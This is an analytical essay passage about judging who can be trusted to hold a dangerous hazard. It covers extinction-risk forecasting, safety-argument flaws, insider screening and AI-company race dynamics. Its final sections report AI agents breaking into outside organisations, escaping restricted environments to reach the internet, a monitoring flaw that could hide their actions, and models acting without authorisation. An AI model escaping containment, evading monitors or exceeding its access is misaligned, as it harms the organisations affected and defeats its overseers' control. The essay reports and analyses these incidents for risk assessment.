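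A single outcome provides very little evidence about which forecaster is better at judging extinction risk. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 6%. If humanity survives, that favours the first forecaster by 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would now be 51.3% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 58 safe centuries, even if both forecasters repeated their figures each time and the centuries were independent.

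Extinction would favour the higher forecast by 6 to 1, but nobody would be alive to score it. This also undermines the incentive to be honest. Forecasters receive a score only if they survive, so the only part of the expected Brier score that matters to them is (1 − q)p², where q is the probability of extinction they believe and p is the one they report. Lower scores are better, and this term is lowest when p is zero, so forecasters who care only about their scores should say that extinction is impossible, whatever they believe.

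### Experts and superforecasters compared

The largest attempt to get careful forecasts of extinction risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts, mostly in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and 80 superforecasters. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. The institute paid them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy, hoping that debate would bring out the best arguments.

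The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and it counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for 2100. Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%.

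The experts and superforecasters exchanged millions of words, but few participants changed their minds. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, describe the convergence as minimal and say they cannot explain why the two groups persuaded each other so little. The groups disagreed most about AI. They were closest, in percentage points, on nuclear war, but even there the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

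Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. That fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be dangerous only when it is much more capable.

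The format may have contributed to the stalemate. Some participants later said that written comments were a poor way to settle such complex disagreements, that replies could take more than a week, and that they lost motivation. One of them had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Different experts or different wording might have produced a different median. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in a million") rather than percentages, their extinction estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought that the format affected the tournament's participants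 less, but nobody had measured by how much.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. They may share a well-founded view about how badly societies handle danger, or they may be gloomier people, and the tournament's results don't show which. The difference between experts and superforecasters matters to somebody choosing a holder because it is large enough to reverse decisions. If the rule were to lock up anything with at least a 3% chance of causing extinction, the median expert would lock up a technology with the overall level of risk they forecast in the tournament, and the median superforecaster would not.

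### Near-term accuracy and long-run views

If the forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions also agreed about extinction, that would be a reason to trust them. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on these 38 with their views about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

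This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. It takes roughly 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article by a member of the research project that first identified superforecasters. With only 38 questions, luck affects the accuracy scores enough to hide a weak correlation, and possibly a moderate one. Many of the questions were also about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. Individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue.

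Experts and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy overall. They differed sharply about AI, though both underestimated how fast it would progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by about 3.7 to 1. That is much stronger evidence than either group would gain from humanity surviving a century.

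The pattern was the same on three other AI benchmarks, where experts assigned the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters assigned them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Multiplying the four ratios of expert to superforecaster probability gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. The real odds are much lower because the four questions were far from independent, since unexpectedly fast progress in AI would affect all of them.

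The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI don't show that they were right about extinction. They also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, but there the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts may have done better on AI simply because they expect all kinds of technology to move quickly.

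Experts have kept underestimating AI since then. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. A reader of the report pointed out that earlier systems had already solved three between them.

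The forecasts in the institute's survey of April and May 2026 may turn out too low as well. The survey asked what length of software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before it closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to those forecasts with more than seven months of the year left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* adds that both groups had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 over the previous nine months, superforecasters more than experts. They were correcting their views as results arrived, as good forecasters should, but someone who is wrong about extinction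 may get no such results until it is too late to act on them.

### Substitutes for waiting

Researchers have looked for ways to reward good long-run forecasts before the outcome is known. One is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's forecasts instead of the event. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if several teams must guess one another's answers and each expects the rest to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

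Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*) tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try hard on questions where effort helps. It can't show that effort helps on questions about extinction, because the researchers have no answers to compare those forecasts with.

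Reciprocal scoring also measures whether forecasters know what others think, and a whole group can be wrong together. If everyone else says 1%, a forecaster with good reasons to believe 3% gets the best score by writing 1%. A superforecaster who correctly predicted the AI result on the mathematics Olympiad would have lost points under reciprocal scoring for disagreeing with colleagues who thought it very unlikely. In the 2022 tournament, participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. They may have been better judges of risk, or just closer to the average view and therefore better at guessing it.

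In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using such measures alongside ordinary accuracy scores. They accept that the measures may improve only plans made one to five years ahead, but argue that even this would be very valuable given how many lives are at stake. A holder deciding whether to release something next month could benefit from forecasts over that period, even if nobody can judge its forecast for 2100.

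Another approach is to use short-run proxy questions, whose answers will be known within a few years and should change people's minds about the long-run risk. If two sides both give an event a 30% chance, its outcome favours neither, so a proxy can help decide between them only if they disagree about how likely it is. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, so most of those questions could do little to settle the argument about extinction.

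McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better nearer-term questions for judging extinction risk. They asked experts to build chains of questions in which the answer to each should affect the forecast for the next. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). All the chains led to the question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers then picked the four nearer-term questions that were most informative about it.

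Breaking a forecast into steps helps people find where they disagree. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each step a 40% chance, given the earlier ones, gets a total of about 1%, while someone who gives each step 60% gets about 8%. Those totals are further apart than the medians of the experts and superforecasters, even though the disagreement at each step is ordinary. About 38 comparable events are enough to tell 40% from 60%.

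But most steps in such a chain have no comparable events, and a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. The outcomes of early steps may be known within a few years. Nobody can safely observe the last step, from a disaster already under way to the death of nearly everyone. Forecasting the early steps well is useful evidence of a forecaster's skill, but that forecaster could still be wrong by a factor of ten about the last step.

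In calibration training, people answer many questions, say how confident they are, and find out how often they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback in their daily work, which is why they are the standard example of good calibration. Somebody who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time can learn to say 70%. This corrects overconfidence but doesn't teach the person which answers are right, so discrimination may not improve. The feedback is also much less informative at the low probabilities used in extinction forecasts. A trainee who gives 100 answers with 70% confidence will see many mistakes, but one who assigns a 0.1% chance to each of 100 events will probably see none of them happen, even if the right figure was 0.3%.

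### When the calculation may be wrong

A holder may have a technical calculation showing that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

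In their example, the risk calculated in a report is one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong dose about 1% or 2% of the time.

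One test case is the safety review of a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Before it started, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would turn the whole Earth into the same matter. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk they had calculated.

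Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the physicists' safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The laboratory was lucky that the correction didn't raise the estimate.

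Some stated probabilities are too small for any argument to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would produce a disastrous black hole. His published analysis was stronger than one would guess from that number, because it combined several arguments. If black holes failed to evaporate as physicists expect, other reasons for thinking them harmless would remain. But the chance of a mistake in any chain of human reasoning is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

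The correction can matter even more for a hazard that people understand less well than particle collisions. Suppose an AI company puts the risk of disaster from releasing a system at 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that its argument is unsound, and a 5% chance of disaster in that case, the total risk is about 1.1%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the case where the argument is unsound, so a good judge would put more effort into finding what the argument leaves out than into refining the 0.1%.

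Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every act that nobody can prove is safe, such as dropping a pencil. They say that without any plausible way for the pencil to end the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, says that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It also argues that decision-makers often have to rely on rough and contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

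Independent checks can reduce the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, looking for separate arguments with the same result, and assigning a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. These checks require a holder of secret knowledge to share it with more people, which raises the risk of a leak. If each reviewer works for another organisation with a 1% chance of leaking in a year, a few reviewers add little risk, and they may find a mistake that would have done far more harm than a leak.

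### Atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

American bomb designers relied on one correct calculation and another that was badly wrong. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly could not. After the war, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out in detail the argument that the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. They still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

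Suppose a physicist in 1945 thought that the first nuclear test could not ignite the atmosphere if the calculation was sound, but saw a 1% chance of a flaw and, given a flaw, a 1% chance of disaster. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, or 230,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.3 billion people. Both 1% figures are invented, but the example shows why a correct-looking proof of impossibility did not make the test an easy decision.

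The atmosphere survived the test in July 1945, but that is almost no evidence that the calculation was sound. On the same figures, the atmosphere had a 99% chance of surviving even if the calculation was flawed, so its survival was only about 1.01 times as likely with a sound calculation as with a flawed one. Better evidence came later from improved measurements of nuclear reactions and from some 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, one about two thousand times as powerful as the first.

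The wrong calculation was of the yield of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model had ignored the energy from lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, which supplied most of the yield. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

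Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory but omitted something important. The designers knew the stakes were high and worked in one of the most exact sciences. Their task was harder in one respect, since they had to predict a particular yield, while the ignition argument only had to show that losses would exceed gains. Yet an overlooked reaction could have invalidated either calculation. Testing the designers' calibration on everyday questions would not have revealed their mistake about lithium-7.

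### Choosing a holder by calibration

Calibration tests are good at catching the worst judges. If an applicant claims to be 99% sure of each answer but is right only 90% of the time, a 29-question test that fails anyone with two or more wrong answers would catch them about 80% of the time. The same test would fail an applicant who really is 99% reliable only about 3% of the time. The 2022 tournament shows that such differences exist. The educated members of the public whom the institute tested were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the tournament's median participant, which puts them at about the third percentile.

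An examiner could also ask applicants how likely their own safety argument is to be flawed. Applicants show a serious weakness in the reasoning the job needs if they answer "zero", estimate the risk at 10⁻⁴⁰ without mentioning that their argument could be flawed, or refuse to give any number that others could later check.

The test could not single out one person, because too many would pass it. One tournament recruited 80 superforecasters, and AI systems may eventually match them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems that year. It treats claims of parity as unreliable because they rest mostly on questions with answers already known. If AI systems catch up, anyone with access to one could get good short-run forecasts, and a high score would be weaker evidence of the judgement of the person who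 submitted them.

The people who pass also disagree about the risk. A reader of the tournament's results noted that several forecasters with especially strong records elsewhere put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. This group is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that there are skilled forecasters on both sides. Choosing between them by their extinction estimates would mean deciding in advance which estimate is right. Critch's discoverer has the same problem when picking three friends who "reason well" about extinction, and could easily pick three who already agree.

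The tournament gives a reason to prefer a panel to any single judge. On the questions with known answers, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, while the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

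## Whether a holder will act on its good judgement

A holder can estimate a risk correctly and still take it, because the holder gets the benefit while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose a company could delay a release at a cost of $2 billion, and the delay would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $10 billion to the world. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so if it is worth $100 billion, the reduction is worth only $1 billion to it. A company that considered only its own finances would not delay, even if it forecast the risk more accurately. To delay, it would have to accept a net loss of $1 billion for other people's sake.

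An insider can face the same conflict, with money, recognition or revenge as the benefit. The holder therefore needs everyone it trusts with access, not only its leaders, to show restraint.

### Screening for rare people

People who would steal or misuse a hazard are rare, which makes them hard to find even with a good test. The National Research Council's review of the evidence, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), illustrates this with an example in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a polygraph test. An examiner asks each person questions and infers from heart rate and other bodily signs whether they are lying. The example assumes a more accurate test than the council thought real polygraphs could be. Examiners can set such a test either to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal employees. The last two columns of the table follow from the council's counts.

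| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Accuse few loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 0.08% |

If b is the share of spies among the employees, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of loyal employees who fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is

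sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

At the first setting, s is 80%, f is 16% and b is 0.1%, so an employee who fails the test has a 0.5% chance of being a spy. If half the employees were spies, that chance would be 83%. The council's 0.1% is not unrealistically low, since the three known spies among about 5,000 people at Los Alamos made up 0.06%.

Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than this. The council based its estimate on 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and a spy has good reason to learn how to beat the test. The council concluded that federal agencies should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees. It thought the tests might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, but that this depends on people believing they work.

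The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If 2,250 people were tested at the first setting in the table, about 360 loyal employees would still fail.

A small holder is less likely to include a spy. If it needs only 30 insiders, each with a 0.1% chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one is a spy is about 3%. If all 30 had passed the test on the first setting, the chance would be about 0.7%. The holder would have to turn away 16% of loyal applicants, which is acceptable when it has many good applicants for each place, but not when only a handful of people understand the hazard.

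### Watching people who already have access

Reliability programmes continue to screen people after they have the job. Before the US armed forces let people work with nuclear weapons, officials investigate their background, review their medical and personnel records and interview them. Supervisors and colleagues then watch them for changes. The Army later adopted a similar programme for its work on dangerous pathogens. US law also requires the FBI to check anyone who wants access to the most dangerous pathogens. Grounds for refusal include a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use and past commitment to a mental institution.

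*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws ten lessons for nuclear managers from security failures in many fields. It describes monitoring for signs such as disgruntlement, mental illness, drug abuse and trouble at home, as well as corruption, recruitment by outsiders and changing political loyalties. These checks mainly test whether a person is stable, honest and free from pressure. They provide little evidence of whether that person would give up a career-making result because it put strangers at a small risk.

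Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, which found that supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of them beforehand. But that figure covers only saboteurs. If colleagues also notice worrying behaviour in 5% of harmless employees, and one employee in 1,000 is a saboteur, then only about 2% of the employees who worry their colleagues are saboteurs. A manager who investigated every case would nearly always find nothing, and might stop investigating.

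Y-12, a site in Tennessee, stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. Its guards stopped checking alarms promptly after a new detection system began producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and hammered on the storage building for some time before anyone checked.

Even unmistakable signs help only if somebody is willing to report them. Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew that he would soon transfer to another base. Some also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his views would look discriminatory.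 The failure was partly that the people watching him did not act on what they knew, because doing so would have made trouble for them.

Bunn and Sagan conclude that a holder needs protection against theft even if its managers believe that every employee is loyal. Some insiders were trustworthy when their employer checked them but changed later. Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, after many years of working at a Russian nuclear plant. Others know how the checks work. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow inside the FBI, searched its database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. Thieves can also coerce honest employees. In 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland stole £26 million from a bank after kidnapping the families of two managers, who could open the vault only by working together.

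### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught the disease and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute who had helped develop an anthrax vaccine. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tried the case.

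A federal judge later authorised a panel of behavioural experts to study Ivins's psychiatric records. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reports that the panel found the FBI's case persuasive and thought that his history of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. The Washington Times (2011) reports that he had not disclosed his illness on medical forms and that officials had not followed up on his troubling behaviour. Good Morning America reported the panel's finding that the disqualifying information was nonetheless in his medical record, where staff could have read it. Ivins was the only custodian of the flask that the FBI identified as the source of the spores, and he could work unobserved in the high-containment laboratories at any hour.

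The panel said that the attacks could have been anticipated and prevented (quoted in KUNC, 2011), though that is easier to say in hindsight. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believes that a bioterrorist profile exists, so officials could not have identified Ivins by comparing him with one, but they could have read his records and removed him for what was in them.

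The scientific case against Ivins is weaker than the FBI claimed. A separate committee reviewed the laboratory evidence and found it consistent with the FBI's conclusion but, in its chair's words, "not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) adds that the committee took no position on anyone's guilt and had not seen classified material. The behavioural panel did endorse the FBI's conclusion, but its agreement is weak evidence because it relied on the investigators' own files and, according to the emptywheel blog post *FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire*, started from the FBI's theory.

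If Ivins was innocent, removing him would not have stopped the letters, but the army had still given someone unsupervised access to its anthrax without properly reading his records. If he was guilty, his case shows why expertise is not enough. He had spent much of his career on anthrax and knew what it does to people. The panel thought he wanted revenge and recognition. Bunn and Sagan think he mainly wanted to renew public interest in the threat of anthrax, which would also have helped his vaccine and his standing, and that he did not mean to kill many people. If they are right, he misjudged the danger of his letters as well as ignoring it. He would also have sincerely wanted others to take a deadly hazard more seriously, and someone choosing a holder could easily mistake that for a qualification.

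### Who volunteers

So far the calculations have assumed that applicants resemble everyone else. But access to a dangerous pathogen or a powerful AI system may attract people who want to misuse it. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would misuse the hazard, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to apply for access. They then make up about 1% of applicants. An applicant who passes the polygraph on its more sensitive setting still has a 0.24% chance of being one of them, compared with 0.1% for an untested person picked at random.

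The tenfold figure is invented, and the effect could go the other way. Some people apply because they worry about the hazard and want to keep it safe, and the National Research Council thought screening might discourage bad applicants. A holder can also invite people who did not ask for access, as Critch's discoverer does with three friends.

Organisations also select themselves, and the unilateralist's curse gives a reason to expect that the wrong ones will become holders even if everyone means well, because those that underestimate the risk are more likely to go ahead. Suppose ten groups could each build an AI system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Each estimates the risk honestly, but some get 1% and others get 15%. The groups that estimate 1% build the system and become holders, while the others find different work.

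### Better us than a less careful rival

The founders of two leading AI companies were worried about AI and built it anyway. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public in Altman and Musk's later lawsuit.

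A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He believed that a company that built it carefully could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without Anthropic. He makes a similar argument about countries: authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

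This reasoning is sound if the careful company replaces a careless one. Suppose a careless company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 2% chance. Replacing the careless company cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. But if both companies operate and their risks are independent, the total risk rises to 11.8%. To bring the total back to 10%, the careful company would have to reduce its rival's risk to about 8.2%.

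Anyone can use the same argument to justify starting a company. If ten founders each believe that they would be the most careful, at least nine are wrong, but all ten have a reason to go ahead. Musk came to distrust OpenAI and founded xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, left and started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By then, distrust of Google had led, directly or indirectly, to at least four new developers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to human-level AI first, and to start helping it. That promise might help, but to keep it OpenAI would have to accept that its rival was both ahead and careful enough.

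Amodei replies that a careful company makes its rivals more careful. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety techniques. He also tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

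The reply is stronger when there are many rivals. If five careless developers each carry a 10% risk, the total risk is 41%. A sixth company with a 2% risk offsets its own risk if it cuts each rival's to about 9.6%, which does not seem hard. But Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. If the extra competition instead raised each rival's risk to 11%, the total would be 45%. His evidence about recruits suggests that Anthropic does influence its rivals, but it comes from his own experience and doesn't show which effect is larger.

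Critics also dispute what a careful developer would do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise gives little protection if the people most likely to found an AI company are those who believe they can build AI safely.

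### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can try to guarantee its restraint by promising it in advance. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards to match its models' abilities, included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

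Pausing puts a company at a greater disadvantage when it has a close competitor, so the change excuses Anthropic in the situation where the restraint condition matters most. A reasonable defence is that one company's pause achieves less when others continue. But in the example with five careless developers, a permanent halt by one would still cut the total risk of a disaster from 41% to 34%, which is a large reduction, though it would be smaller if that developer's staff and customers moved to the other four. The episode is also evidence about Anthropic's later promises, since outsiders now know that it may withdraw a pledge when keeping it seems to require too great a sacrifice.

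### What the companies held back in 2026

Actions are better evidence of restraint than promises, and by the end of 2026 there were several to examine. OpenAI first paused in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a second reason for the pause: early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The pause was therefore partly a response to harm and partly a precaution. OpenAI said its tighter security had caused significant costs and delays but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20%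 to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Anthropic also acted after harm had occurred. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. At the end of August it said it had halted external tests of this kind and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. In a separate review, the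 safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the same pause, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its best public model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among the company's researchers, who had seen unauthorised behaviour. This is better evidence of restraint than either training pause, because OpenAI gave up a product before it had harmed any customer. But OpenAI gave up fairly little. It had planned the release for October, and on 17 November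 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. If that model replaced the shelved one, the company lost between two and seven weeks, during which it could still sell the original Astra.

Anthropic had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Of the four training pauses by the two companies, this is the only one that did not follow a break-in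 or an escape by the company's own models.

A six-week pause uses up a substantial part of a lead if, as Amodei says, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. These transfers may set it back more than the pause.

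Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning that the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day. There is some evidence that the delay is real. In its listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month. It had also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue.

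The same announcement shows that Anthropic does less than Amodei recommends. He wants the law to make AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei could answer that a long wait does more good when every company has to observe it. Even so, under competition Anthropic has accepted less than a quarter of the delay its chief executive thinks right.

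OpenAI has since made it easier to stop its models. In November it introduced Control Room, which can halt any research run within 35 seconds and blocks every request to the models it covers if Control Room itself fails (The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). This makes restraint more likely, because people are more willing to stop something when stopping is quick and easy. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches notes that they gave no threshold at which OpenAI would stop.

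We know about these cases because the companies chose to announce them or could not hide them. Nobody outside the companies knows how often staff thought a risk too high and their company went ahead anyway. Exame, summarising interviews by the news site Axios, reports that employees of both companies found some unreleased models harder to control in internal tests, and that some of these models may never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt. Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to start pretraining, and Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on security. If Anthropic extended the delay while OpenAI trained a competing model, that would be stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.

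## How outsiders can check a holder that must keep secrets

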